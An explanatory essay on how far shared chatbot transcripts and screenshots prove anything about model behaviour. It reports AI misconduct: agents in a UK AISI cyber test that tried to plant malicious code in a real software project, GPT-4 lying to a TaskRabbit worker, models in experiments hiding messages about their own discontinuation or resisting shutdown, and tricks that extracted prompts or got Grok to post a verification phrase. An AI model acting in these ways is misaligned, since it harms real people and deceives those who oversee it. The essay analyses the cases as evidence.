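# Shared chatbot transcripts and screenshots as evidence about model behavior

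## What a shared transcript records and how a reply is produced

A chatbot transcript is a record of an exchange between a person and a large language model, the kind of program that runs ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some people publish transcripts as evidence. For example, a user might post a screenshot of one strange reply and conclude that the model flatters people or fears being switched off. AI companies also argue from excerpts, including Anthropic, which makes Claude. Its essay on why chatbots seem human, *The persona selection model*, mentions near its start a reply in which Claude told staff it would deliver snacks in person "wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie".

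A shared excerpt is evidence, but how much it proves depends on two facts it rarely shows. The model received more text than the transcript includes, and it could have produced a different reply to that same text.

### How a chat reply comes about

When a user sends a message, the app combines it with other text and passes all of it to the model as one long text, called the context. The context usually starts with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that a company or developer places before the user's first message. It may also include material from memory, an app feature that carries information from a user's earlier chats and other sources into new ones. The whole conversation so far comes next. Any part of the context that does not appear in the shared transcript is hidden context.

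The model keeps nothing between turns, so the conversation has to be sent to it again each time. OpenAI's developer guide to conversation state describes each request as "independent and stateless". For the model to explain an earlier joke, a program must send the joke back along with the question, or have OpenAI's servers do so. A developer can also send back text that no model wrote, and so have a model continue a conversation that never took place. The guide sets up a knock-knock joke using alternating user and assistant messages, and *Create a conversation*, an OpenAI reference page for the same service, describes assistant messages only as "presumed to have been generated by the model".

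The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, given the context. A token is a word or a piece of one, about 3.5 English characters for Claude according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The software then chooses one token using those probabilities, a step that Third Bit's *How LLMs Work* calls sampling. It adds the token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply is complete. At that rate, a reply of 700 characters takes around 200 sampling steps.

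OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the point with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". If the model gave these words probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent (made-up figures), about three in ten completions over many runs would use "around" or "back". OpenAI concludes that ChatGPT may give different answers to the same question.

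For a whole reply the probabilities multiply. If c is the context and t₁, t₂, … tₙ are the tokens of the reply, then

P(reply | c) = P(t₁ | c) × P(t₂ | c, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | c, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on the tokens already drawn, so an early draw steers everything after it. Suppose a model has just finished correcting a text. At that point it stops 98 times in 100, and the other two times it starts a further sentence with "I". Once the "I" is there, each of the following words may be quite likely. The result is a fluent, assured remark that hangs on one improbable draw, and nothing in its wording gives that away. (The exact wording of almost any long reply is wildly improbable, dull replies included, so the useful question is how often a given *kind* of reply turns up.)

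A reply drawn at random in this way is called a sample, and a screenshot normally shows only one. Developers can reduce the randomness through sampling settings such as temperature, though Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at a temperature of 0.

Many current models also generate reasoning before the visible answer. The answer builds on this reasoning, which takes up room in the context window, the limit on how much text a single request can involve. Readers of a transcript seldom see the reasoning in full, and even developers may not. OpenAI, for example, returns it to them in encrypted form by default.

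### Base models and chat models

Two different kinds of model use this same drawing procedure. In the first phase of training, pretraining, a developer trains the model to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to continue text. *The persona selection model*, the longer post behind Anthropic's essay, gives an example in which the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a story about a man whose ex-colleague asks him to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story well, the model needs some representation of what each character wants and knows, and in this sense a base model learns to simulate characters.

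A base model can act as a crude chatbot if the text it has to continue looks like a chat. The developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", puts the request in the user's turn and has the model complete the Assistant's turn. In 2021, Askell and colleagues put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the request, which made another helpful answer the likely continuation. Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it further on such dialogues. In this stage, called post-training, they reinforce helpful and accurate replies and discourage poor ones. The familiar apps run chat models, which still reply by completing the Assistant's turn.

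It matters whether a transcript came from a base model or a chat model. If a base model is given the opening of a story about a frightened robot and continues it with more fright, it is doing what it was trained to do, and we learn little from the result. The same words need more explanation if a chat model wrote them in answer to an ordinary request.

Anthropic's account is that a chat model still enacts a character after post-training, which refines the character without changing its basic nature. Anthropic uses this account to explain why chatbots produce emotional language. Claude models have expressed distress at repeated requests for harmful content, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has produced expressions of panic while playing Pokémon. Anthropic knows of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly encourage such language. If the account is right, a chat model could produce a line about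 fear without having been trained or tricked into it, so a reader shouldn't dismiss a transcript just because the line sounds too human. Anthropic is confident that the account captures an important part of how present assistants behave, but is unsure how complete it is.

The account also gives a reason not to read too much into one reply. According to *The persona selection model*, training leaves a range of possible Assistants, and both chance and the earlier conversation affect which one appears in a given run. Some inputs even make a chat model drop the Assistant character and produce text like a base model's.

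### Apps and developer interfaces

Most people use chat models through a web or phone app. Developers can also use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model. Anthropic's *Create a Message* describes the basic operation, in which the developer sends a structured list of messages and the model generates the next one. With an API, the developer writes the system prompt or leaves it out, and has at least some control over the sampling settings.

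An app makes most of those choices for the user. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps put a system prompt at the start of every conversation, and updates to that prompt do not apply to the API. A question typed into the Claude app therefore reaches the model in a different context from the same question sent through the API, even if the model is identical. Getting a bland answer to a screenshot's question through the API is thus only weak evidence against the screenshot.

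### The forms a transcript takes

A screenshot shows how part of a conversation looked at one moment, including any names, labels or times that weren't cropped out. It isn't linked to the account it came from. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* presents share links as a replacement for the "old and burdensome method of sharing screenshots". People still use screenshots, probably because a picture appears directly in a social media feed, while a link needs a click.

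A share link preserves a copy of the conversation on the company's website, so the reader does not have to rely on the poster's copying. The copy may still be partial. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that a link from a personal account holds what was in the conversation when the user created or last updated the link. The user can also limit it to a single response. These links are anonymous by default. A link from a company workspace, by contrast, opens only for eligible members of that workspace and can include messages the user adds after sharing.

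Claude's public links are snapshots too, and according to Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats*, they leave out attached files. If a user attached a document and asked about it, a reader of the link sees the question without the document. Claude's links are view-only, but a reader can continue a shared ChatGPT conversation in a separate, private copy in their own account. On either service, the owner can remove the link at any time, leaving readers with only any copies other people made.

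Pasted text preserves only the wording that the poster copied. It is the easiest form to search and quote, but also the easiest to alter, since changing a word takes no skill.

An account export saves the user's stored conversations as data files. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes a ZIP archive that contains the conversations in JSON, a text format that programs can read, and a viewer that opens in a browser. The archive can take up to seven days to arrive. It also lists the account's shared conversations, so the user can match a public link to the original conversation. Claude's export contains conversation and account data but not the original uploads, according to Anthropic's *Export your Claude data*. Unlike a screenshot or a shared link, an export shows an excerpt alongside the account's other chats. But it omits chats the user had already deleted, and few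 people will want to give a stranger their whole archive.

A program log records what a developer's software sent to the API and what came back, as far as the developer chose to save it. A full log is by far the most informative form because it contains the system prompt, every message, the model name and the settings. OpenAI also stores API responses for 30 days by default, and developers can look them up in a dashboard unless they have turned storage off.

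### Prompt explorers

Many striking transcripts come from prompt explorers, people who study models informally through long or unusual conversations and publish what they find. The practice took shape in 2020, when OpenAI gave outsiders access to GPT-3, a base model, and writers began to post long collections of its poems, parodies and dialogues, with advice on how to get them. One circle formed around a pseudonymous writer called janus, also known as repligate. The circle's own wiki, on its page *Janus*, describes them as possibly "a made-up character" and dates their first appearance to 2020, on the Discord chat server of the AI research group EleutherAI. janus spent hundreds of hours with GPT-3 and built Loom, a tool that generates several continuations from the same point and lets the user pick which to follow, so a finished Loom text is one path through a branching tree. *The persona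 selection model* cites their 2022 writing, among other work, for the idea that language models simulate characters. Today's explorers post on X, LessWrong, Discord and Reddit. Admirers call some of them "LLM whisperers", while critics on the same forums complain that all they ever see is models going a bit crazy. Explorers often seek unusual replies on purpose, and a reader who comes across one of their transcripts in a feed may not know that.

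### An invented screenshot

This example is invented, but posts like it are common. An account on X posts a cropped screenshot from a chatbot app. It shows a user's message, "Could you proofread this poem for me?", then the last few lines of the poem, then the reply. The reply corrects two commas and ends with "I should tell you that I'm afraid of being replaced." The poster has written above the picture, "All I wanted was the commas." Thousands of people share the post, many of them convinced that the chatbot has accidentally revealed something.

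The picture leaves these questions open:

- Who wrote the sentence about being afraid? A model may have produced it. The poster may also have edited the page before taking the screenshot.
- What came before? The crop cuts off the top of the conversation, where there could be an hour of talk about discontinued chatbots, or nothing. The missing lines of the poem might themselves be about a machine that has outlived its use. And no crop, however generous, would show the system prompt.
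- How many tries did it take? The poster may have asked once, or asked sixty times and kept the best one.
- Which model replied? The look of the app does not settle this, since one app can offer several models and companies keep replacing them.
- Which sampling settings applied? An ordinary app user probably couldn't say. Someone working through an API could have chosen them, and could have made the result look like an app afterwards.

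## Deciding what claim the transcript is meant to support

People who post a transcript often leave their claim vague. "Look what it said" might mean that the model can give such a reply, or that the reply shows what the model is really like. These claims need very different evidence, so it helps to write the claim down in one sentence before checking anything else. This can also save work, because the number of attempts behind a screenshot hardly matters if the claim is only that the model can do this, though it matters a great deal if the claim is that the model often does.

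One excerpt can be used to support at least five claims. In the table, a transcript is genuine if the named model wrote the reply in the conversation shown.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What one genuine transcript adds |
|---|---|---|
| The model can produce this | One case | Settles it |
| The model does this often | Many samples under stated conditions, including those where nothing happened | One case, with no total to set it against |
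| The model does this in ordinary use | Conversations that nobody set up to get the behavior | Shows that it happened once, if the conversation was an ordinary one |
| A named cause produced it | Runs with the cause compared with runs without it | A guess to test |
| It reveals a lasting trait | The same tendency in many different situations, with other explanations ruled out | Very little |

A single transcript can also refute a claim. If a company says its model never gives a certain kind of advice, one genuine transcript of it doing so is enough.

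### One incident and the five claims

A recent incident shows how much these claims differ, even for investigators with full logs. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. Some agents went beyond the exercise and took action against real people on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. In its *Incident Report*, UK AISI concluded that the behavior was "possible, sustained, and new", and a single log would have been enough to establish that it was possible.

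The investigators had to go through all the runs to say how often it happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it happened in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five. One agent had left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left behind. The runs were therefore not fully independent, so they provide less evidence about the rate than 43 separate trials would.

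The figure also doesn't apply to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. It found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and said it could not yet tell how likely the behavior was in other contexts. The LessWrong post *we should start looking for scheming in the wild* defines "in the wild" as any setting that nobody created to measure something. That is a reasonable definition of ordinary use, but for shared transcripts we should also exclude conversations that somebody steered towards a strange reply.

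The cause was harder to determine. In several runs, a faulty task prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Someone with only one of those logs would probably have blamed the prompt. But UK AISI found that agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the full explanation.

A claim that a transcript shows a lasting trait of one particular model needs a comparison with other models, because the same conduct may be common to most current models. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the test and found problems that were especially prominent in Mythos 5, though models from other companies showed similar ones.

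### Abilities and dispositions

When GPT-3 came out in 2020, people posted excerpts to show what it could not do. A writer who was publishing collections of its output objected that sampling can show that a model has some knowledge, but not that it lacks it. A failure may come from a badly worded prompt, too few examples or unsuitable sampling settings. The test of ability is whether any prompt works. The writer compared this to an IQ test, which people can easily fail on purpose but are unlikely to ace by accident.

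Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis looked for questions GPT-3 would get wrong by trying them on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a modified version of the model. Douglas Summers-Stay then gave the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, which answered half of them correctly.

The argument has limits even for abilities. Random guessing gets a four-option question right one time in four, and a correct answer of any length proves little if the hidden context contained it. Outside those cases, one success is strong evidence of an ability, because having an ability means succeeding in at least some contexts.

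A disposition is a tendency to do something, and here the argument mostly fails. We want to know what the model does across the contexts that people actually give it. Let w(c) be the share of ordinary conversations that have context c. Then, adding up over all contexts,

rate in ordinary use = Σ w(c) × P(behavior | c)

A transcript shows that a model can produce a behavior in one context, but not how common that context is in ordinary use. Suppose a prompt gets a model to profess fear nine times in ten, but only one ordinary conversation in a million contains anything like that prompt. Such prompts then add less than one in a million to the overall rate at which the model professes fear.

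A prompt can also supply the behavior itself. A short instruction can easily make a model play a frightened robot, though it can't give the model a knowledge of Portuguese that it lacks. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about experiments in which models resist being shut down. The model may have a general tendency towards self-preservation, or researchers may be able to produce almost any behavior with a setting built for the purpose, in which case self-preservation is just one example. One striking result fits both explanations. This is part of why UK AISI calls testing whether models will misbehave "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what they can do.

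The value of a negative result also depends on the claim. If a model handles a thousand ordinary proofreading requests without professing fear, we have learned a good deal about how it behaves when people ask it to proofread, but some other prompt might still lead it to profess fear.

How rare a prompt is in ordinary conversation hardly matters when the concern is deliberate misuse, because an attacker can use the same prompt every time. A transcript in which a bizarre prompt gets a model to give usable instructions for a weapon deserves attention even if nobody else would ever type that prompt.

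### The dispute over anecdotes

Professional researchers face the same problem. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI, 2025) argued that much of the best-known evidence in research on AI scheming was anecdotal. Scheming means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend.

The GPT-4 system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, describes how GPT-4 tried to get a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out, by pretending to be a blind person. People who retell the story usually leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model couldn't browse. OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders can't tell what other hints the model received. Many have used the episode to argue that GPT-4 tended to deceive people, but it is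 poor evidence for that, though decent evidence that the model could write a plausible lie.

Caveats don't reliably stop others from citing an example as firmer evidence than it is. Summerfield and colleagues quote a simulated stock trader study that called its single example an "existence proof" and declined to draw conclusions about likelihood. The critics accept the use of examples but want each one to come with a count of how often the behavior appeared and a clear description of the circumstances.

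One researcher who had worked on four of the criticized papers replied on LessWrong and accepted much of this. The researcher agreed that controls are essential for claims about how likely a model is to misbehave. A model will show almost any tendency if told to, so a demonstration without controls provides almost no information. But the researcher defended existence proofs for other purposes. A sufficiently sophisticated act can demonstrate a capability by itself if it could not have happened by chance. And in red-teaming, where testers deliberately look for failures, one failure is enough to refute a claim such as "the model always follows its rules".

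Summerfield and colleagues anticipated the argument that anecdotes are good enough evidence for worst cases. They give the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. We can't tell from one call whether the player cheats or made a mistake. That is right if the question is the player's honesty, but one wrong call would disprove a claim that the player never makes any. The two sides mostly agree on what a single excerpt proves, and they differ mainly on how useful an existence proof is and how far researchers are to blame when others read too much into one.

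Järviniemi co-authored one of the criticized papers, and *Propensity Inference* addresses the criticism directly. The team built 11 scenarios in which a model could act against people's wishes, for example by hiding a message that recommended discontinuing it. They varied 12 features of the scenarios independently and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. Some of the largest effects came from whether the instructions gave the model a goal, discouraged acting in ways humans would disapprove of, or encouraged independent action. Conflict between the model's goal and what the humans wanted also had a large effect. A threat to replace or restrict the model was not among the four strongest factors. The model's behavior in a dramatic transcript may therefore be due more to an ordinary line in the system prompt than to the events in the story.

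Järviniemi and colleagues also describe a mistake that anyone who experiments with prompts can make. Their first scenarios typically produced no misbehavior, so they had to adjust them to get some. Someone might similarly rewrite a prompt about a model's replacement until the model sounds afraid, then delete the mention of replacement, see less fear, and conclude that the threat was the cause. But they had tuned the prompt to produce fear with the threat in it, partly by keeping lucky results, so almost any change would probably reduce the fear. The researchers call this circular analysis. To limit it, they tested their adjustments on randomly chosen versions of each scenario and on randomly chosen models.

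### What a reply shows and what it says

In many popular transcripts, a model talks about itself, writing for example that it resents its rules or that it lied to please the user. Such a transcript shows that the model produced those words in that context, but it isn't enough on its own to establish whether they are true.

We often skip this distinction with people, for good reasons. According to Benson-Tilsen's *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), someone who asserts something implies that they believe it on reasonable grounds, stakes some reputation on it and remains available for follow-up questions. Benson-Tilsen argues that text from a language model comes with none of this, and describes a sentence from one as "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". The essay is mainly about people who publish a chatbot's text as though a person had written it, but its account of testimony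 also applies to shared transcripts. The only person testifying in a shared transcript is the poster, who vouches that the exchange took place and whom we can question about it.

Some commenters thought the essay denied too much. One wrote that anyone who interacts with these models can see that there is thought behind the words. Benson-Tilsen replied that models may well have the mental states needed for grammar or simple facts, but lack the deeper ones that generate concepts. Another commenter distinguished claims that anyone can check from claims that depend on their source, a distinction that holds whoever is right about models' mental states. If a language model turns out to have written a post containing a huge number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, the number is as good as before because anyone can check it. But if a model turns out to have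 written what were presented as Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of abuses, the accounts become worthless. A model's remark that it feels trapped is closer to the veterans' accounts, since its value depends on whether the source was in a position to know.

We can question a chatbot more easily than a book, as other readers have pointed out, but each answer is one more sample of the model's output. If a developer planted a confession in the conversation and then asked the model why it had confessed, we could learn nothing about the confession's origin from the model's explanation, however fluent.

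The AISI incident gives a reason for caution about predicting what a model will do from what it says. In simulated versions of the incident, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its reasoning often described the targets as simulated, on invalid grounds. Anyone who saw only the model's answers would have predicted its behavior wrongly. We should also expect the reverse error, where a model writes something menacing but never acts on it.

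It is also unclear whether a confession would reveal a trait of the model or of a character it is playing. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster is little evidence of the actor's own desires. The researcher who replied to them agreed, but noted that users mostly deal with one character, the default assistant, so its apparent beliefs and desires matter for safety regardless of what underlies them. On that view, a transcript could be evidence about the assistant character, but only if that character was the one speaking, and after two hours of role-play it may not have been.

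### The claim in the invented screenshot

In the invented example, the caption "All I wanted was the commas" suggests ordinary use, while the people who share the post claim that the chatbot has a lasting fear and revealed it by accident. If the picture is genuine, it shows that a chatbot at least once ended a proofreading reply with a sentence about fear of being replaced, in a context we can only partly see. It shows that this can happen in ordinary use only if the part of the conversation that was cropped out was ordinary too. Supporting the claim about hidden fear would require similar signs in quite different conversations, including some where neither the poem nor the user had brought up replacement. A careful person could share the picture with the caption "A chatbot added this to my proofreading", which claims much less but still assumes that a chatbot wrote the sentence.

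## Checking that the exchange is genuine

A transcript can mislead us in four ways about where the model's words came from. Someone may have faked the screenshot, altered the text of a real exchange, or written the words credited to the model. The model may also have written them in response to an instruction that the transcript leaves out, so a post can be misleading even if every visible word is accurate.

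### Fabricated images

People can fake a chatbot screenshot without editing an image. Desktop browsers include developer tools that let users change the text of a page on their own screen, so a chatbot can appear to have written anything. A screenshot of the altered page accurately shows what was on the screen, so it contains no traces of image editing for forensic tools to detect.

Careless fakers leave clues, such as a page layout that the company had already replaced when the named model came out. A checker can look for the original on the site, or ask the poster for a share link or a screen recording in which they reload the page. Reloading removes simple edits, but a patient faker can have a script restore them after each reload. If the chat was private and the poster supplies nothing further, a good fake may be impossible to detect.

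In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, which are generated summaries above its search results, to all US users, and screenshots of absurd ones spread quickly. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote on the company's blog on 30 May that many of the screenshots were fake. She said that overviews giving advice about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant had never appeared, and encouraged people to run the searches themselves. But she also acknowledged real failures, including an answer to a question about how many rocks to eat, and said Google had already made more than a dozen changes to the system. So by then, failing to reproduce an overview was weak evidence that a screenshot of it was fake. Outsiders couldn't check Google's records as the company could, so they had to rely on its account.

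### Edited text

The best-known edited transcript came with a notice that it had been edited. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, published a conversation with LaMDA, a chatbot Google had not released, under the title *Is LaMDA Sentient?* His introduction explained that he and a collaborator had joined several chat sessions into one and edited some of their own prompts for readability, marking where they did so, but had never edited LaMDA's replies. The internal version, which the Washington Post made public, described nine conversations over two days and added that the authors had reordered some exchanges and cut tangents.

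Editing the questions in a transcript changes the evidence, even if the replies are left alone. If an editor tidies a question or moves it to follow a different answer, readers see the reply in a context that didn't produce it. This can make a leading question look neutral even when no one intends to deceive. Lemoine deserves credit for disclosing the edits, but hardly anyone outside Google could ask LaMDA the original questions.

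A reply that answers a slightly different question from the one shown, or refers to something missing, may indicate that the transcript was edited. Comparing the text with an account export or a program log is a better check, because without one, readers can't detect an exchange that was cleanly deleted.

### Human authors and unseen instructions

A person can also write the model's side of a conversation, as in the knock-knock joke from OpenAI's guide, and software can display the result as a chat. Style is a poor guide to authorship because people can imitate chatbots or ask another chatbot to do it. It is more useful to find out who controls the account, what they gain from the post and whether they have a log.

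If the model did write the words, a checker can ask for the whole conversation and any standing instructions. Sometimes a reply reveals an instruction by repeating its wording. Often it doesn't, and then only the poster or the company could disclose the instruction.

### Moltbook

All four problems occurred together on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in late January 2026. AI agents post there, and humans are supposed only to watch. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to a user's computer and accounts. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents discussing their consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and planning a "total purge" of humanity. Andrej Karpathy, who was on OpenAI's founding team, called the agents' behavior the most incredible thing of its kind he had seen recently.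 He soon conceded that much of the content was "explicitly prompted and fake", as Field (2026) reported in *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*.

Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* quotes Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, on the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He traced two to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps and found that the third showed a post that did not exist.

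These findings vary in strength, so debunkings need checking too. If a post is missing from a public forum, that is good evidence of a fake, though the post may have been deleted. A link to a marketer shows a motive but doesn't show who wrote the words, and Stewart told Field only that humans seemed to have written or at least directed some of the viral posts. Business Today (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review as saying, more firmly, that a human pretending to be a bot wrote a post Karpathy had shared. Confirming that a human wrote the post, rather than told a bot what to write, would require an admission or a log.

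Finding the original post on Moltbook did not prove that an AI wrote it. The security company Wiz found a database key exposed in the site's code, which let anyone read and change the whole database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, a person could post as an agent with a basic web request, and the site had no way to verify that an agent was an AI. Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that Gal Nagli of Wiz could also rewrite existing posts. Wiz counted about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. That average is probably a poor guide to the typical owner, because Nagli had his own agent register a million accounts.

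Verification on Moltbook did not reliably prevent impersonation. Owners verified an agent by posting a code phrase on another social network. The hacker Jamieson O'Reilly tricked Grok, the chatbot that answers users on X, into posting such a phrase, which gave him control of a verified Grok account on Moltbook.

Even when an agent did write a post, its owner had usually shaped it. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the configuration files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, some tightly and others loosely. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, interviewed 11 owners, all of whom had given their agents guidance or source material. Of 53 owners they surveyed, 50 had changed their agent's setup. The survey covered only agents whose posts were unusually distinctive, so its results can't be generalized to the average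 owner, but distinctive agents are the most likely to be screenshotted. Readers of a post don't see this material or the other posts the agent had just read, though a thread about robot consciousness also prompts agents to write more on the subject.

People probably didn't type everything on Moltbook. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* that there were too many comments, arriving too quickly, for humans to have written them all. When he asked his own agent to take part, it wrote comments much like the rest. He still warned that any particularly interesting post might have started with a human.

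### Tracing the viral stories by their timing

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate agents from people across the whole site, using 226,938 posts from the first two weeks. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, every four hours or more on Moltbook, and decide whether to post. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while a person prompting it will disturb the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation,

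CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Gaps between posts of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours give a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.1, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 30 hours give one above 1.5. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as mixed. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had the five posts needed for a score. Li classed 15.3 per cent of these as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and 29.9 per cent as mixed.

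Li then searched for the earliest post on each of six viral themes and looked up its author's class. Moltbook had gone offline after the security breach, so Li also compared how common each theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of the first poster | Fall in share of content after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Human-influenced | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Human-influenced | 2.9-fold |
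| Cryptocurrency promotion | Human-influenced | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold |
| Talk of "my human" | Could not be classified | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Could not be classified | 1.6-fold |

None of the six themes clearly began with an autonomous agent, but autonomous accounts were a small minority. If each of the four themes with a classified first poster had been started by a random classified account, the chance of finding no autonomous one would be 0.847⁴, or about 51 per cent. The result is therefore about as consistent with chance as with human seeding.

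Li writes in the abstract that four of the six themes traced to accounts with irregular timing, but the results show only three. Li counted the fourth, hostility to humans, because it fell so sharply after the shutdown. A sharp fall is a doubtful test of human influence, because talk of "my human" fell more than the three themes with human-influenced first posters, and Li attributes that phrase to topics Moltbook itself suggested to agents. The search for each theme's origin is also rough. In Li's earlier version, words such as "existence" and "awareness" were enough to count as talk of consciousness, so the first match may not be the source of anything that went viral.

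There are no confirmed cases to test the timing measure against. An autonomous agent would look human-influenced if its computer kept crashing, and an agent whose owner prompted it on a timer would look autonomous. Promotional language and owners' profiles might have supported the classifications, but neither was significantly associated with them. Li therefore relies mainly on the shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. But Li reports in one place that human-influenced accounts came back first, and in another that the scheduled agents did. The study is good evidence that irregular posting was common on Moltbook, but Stewart's method of looking up the post and its owner is more informative about any particular screenshot.

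*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) studied how Moltbook accounts described themselves. Because there was no independent confirmation that all the accounts were non-human, the paper limited its findings to text that reads as though an agent wrote it.

### What a share link proves

A link that opens on the chatbot company's domain is the best evidence of authenticity most posters can offer. It shows that the service holds this exchange, which rules out a retyped page or a doctored picture. The reader has to open the link and check the domain, because a screenshot of a shared page can be edited and a lookalike address can display anything.

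Moltbook posts also had addresses on the company's own domain, but they were much weaker evidence because Moltbook accepted finished text from outside. As O'Reilly put it, "who knows what generated it before it got there". ChatGPT and Claude normally generate the replies on their own systems and save them, so someone would have to break into the service or have help from inside to forge one.

A share link does not prove that the behavior was unprompted. Suppose a user tells ChatGPT, "End your next answer by saying you are afraid", and then shares only that answer. The link is authentic and the model did write the sentence. An instruction saved in the account's settings could have the same effect without appearing in the conversation.

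A missing link to the chat proves little by itself, because the chat may contain private material or the poster may have deleted it. Its absence is more suspicious when the poster makes a dramatic claim, says the chat still exists, and won't share even the reply in question.

### Signed replies

Companies could let readers verify a transcript without trusting the poster or visiting a website. The service would add a digital signature, a code that only it can produce but anyone can check, and changing a single character of the transcript would make the check fail. A useful signature would cover

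hash(context), reply, model version, time

A hash is a short fingerprint of a text. If the service included a hash of the context, it could keep its system prompt private, and anyone who later obtained the full context could confirm that it was the real one. A signature would still be valid if the user had told the model what to say.

The encrypted connection between a browser and a website doesn't prove to others what the website sent. Both ends share the same secret keys, so a user could forge a message and claim that it came from the server. With TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, a second party holds part of the keys during the session and can then vouch for what the server sent, without the website's cooperation. The user may black out parts of the record before showing it, so a notarized transcript can still omit important text.

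Some smaller services sign replies. NEAR AI, which runs open models inside secured hardware, lets developers fetch a signature covering hashes of the request and the response. The main consumer apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, do not appear to offer signed chats. Google watermarks Gemini's text with SynthID, which slightly biases the choice of words in a pattern a detector can find. A watermark can suggest that Gemini wrote a long passage, but a single sentence is too short for a reliable result, and the watermark doesn't record what the user asked.

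### Checking the invented screenshot

In the invented example, the cropped picture could show a web page whose text was retyped, and studying it more closely would not help. A checker would do better to ask the poster for a share link. Suppose the link opens on the chatbot company's domain and shows only the single reply, with the two corrected commas and the sentence about being replaced. The checker can then accept that the chatbot wrote the sentence, but the poster could still have asked for it in the previous message or in the account's settings.

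## Finding out what the chat app added out of sight

A share link on the chatbot company's own site shows that the chatbot wrote the reply, but not what else was in the context. The company, the user's settings and the user's other chats may all have contributed text. It is worth asking about this even if most accounts have ordinary settings. Suppose that a strange remark turns up in one reply in 1,000 on an ordinary account, and in every second reply on an account with an instruction that encourages it. Suppose also that one account in 100 has such an instruction and that all accounts are equally active. With these made-up figures, the share of strange remarks that come from accounts with the instruction is

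(0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83

About five in six strange remarks would then come from one per cent of accounts, so a reader who assumed that a strange remark came from an ordinary account would usually be wrong.

The poster can normally see more of the hidden context than a reader can, but nobody outside the company can be sure of seeing all of it.

### The company's prompt and the user's instructions

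Neither the user nor a later reader sees the company's system prompt in the chat. Some companies publish their prompts, but a published prompt may differ from the one in use. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". The programmer Simon Willison reasonably guessed from Grok's published prompt that the cause was a passage allowing politically incorrect claims. xAI then blamed other lines that were missing from the prompts it had published, including one about not being afraid to offend people.

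Another approach is to ask the chatbot for its prompt. When OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, Willison asked in several ways for the instructions behind it and got the same text each time. That is fairly good evidence that the text is the real prompt, because a chatbot making up a prompt would probably vary the wording.

Asking a chatbot for its system prompt does not always give a clear result. When a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of Grok at the time, for its prompt, it replied that it couldn't show it. The user asked whether its instructions forbade this, and it answered yes. Willison first took this as a deliberate restriction, then added that a display fault might have hidden the text. Another user did get a prompt out of Grok 4 Heavy, but the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt by searching for it. The model's "yes" was only another sampled output,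 so it doesn't establish that xAI had told the model to keep its prompt secret.

Custom instructions are requests that a user writes once in the settings and ChatGPT applies to every chat. Users on most paid plans can save up to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, while those on the Free and Go plans can save up to 1,500. The user can read them at any time, but people who open a shared link cannot, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*.

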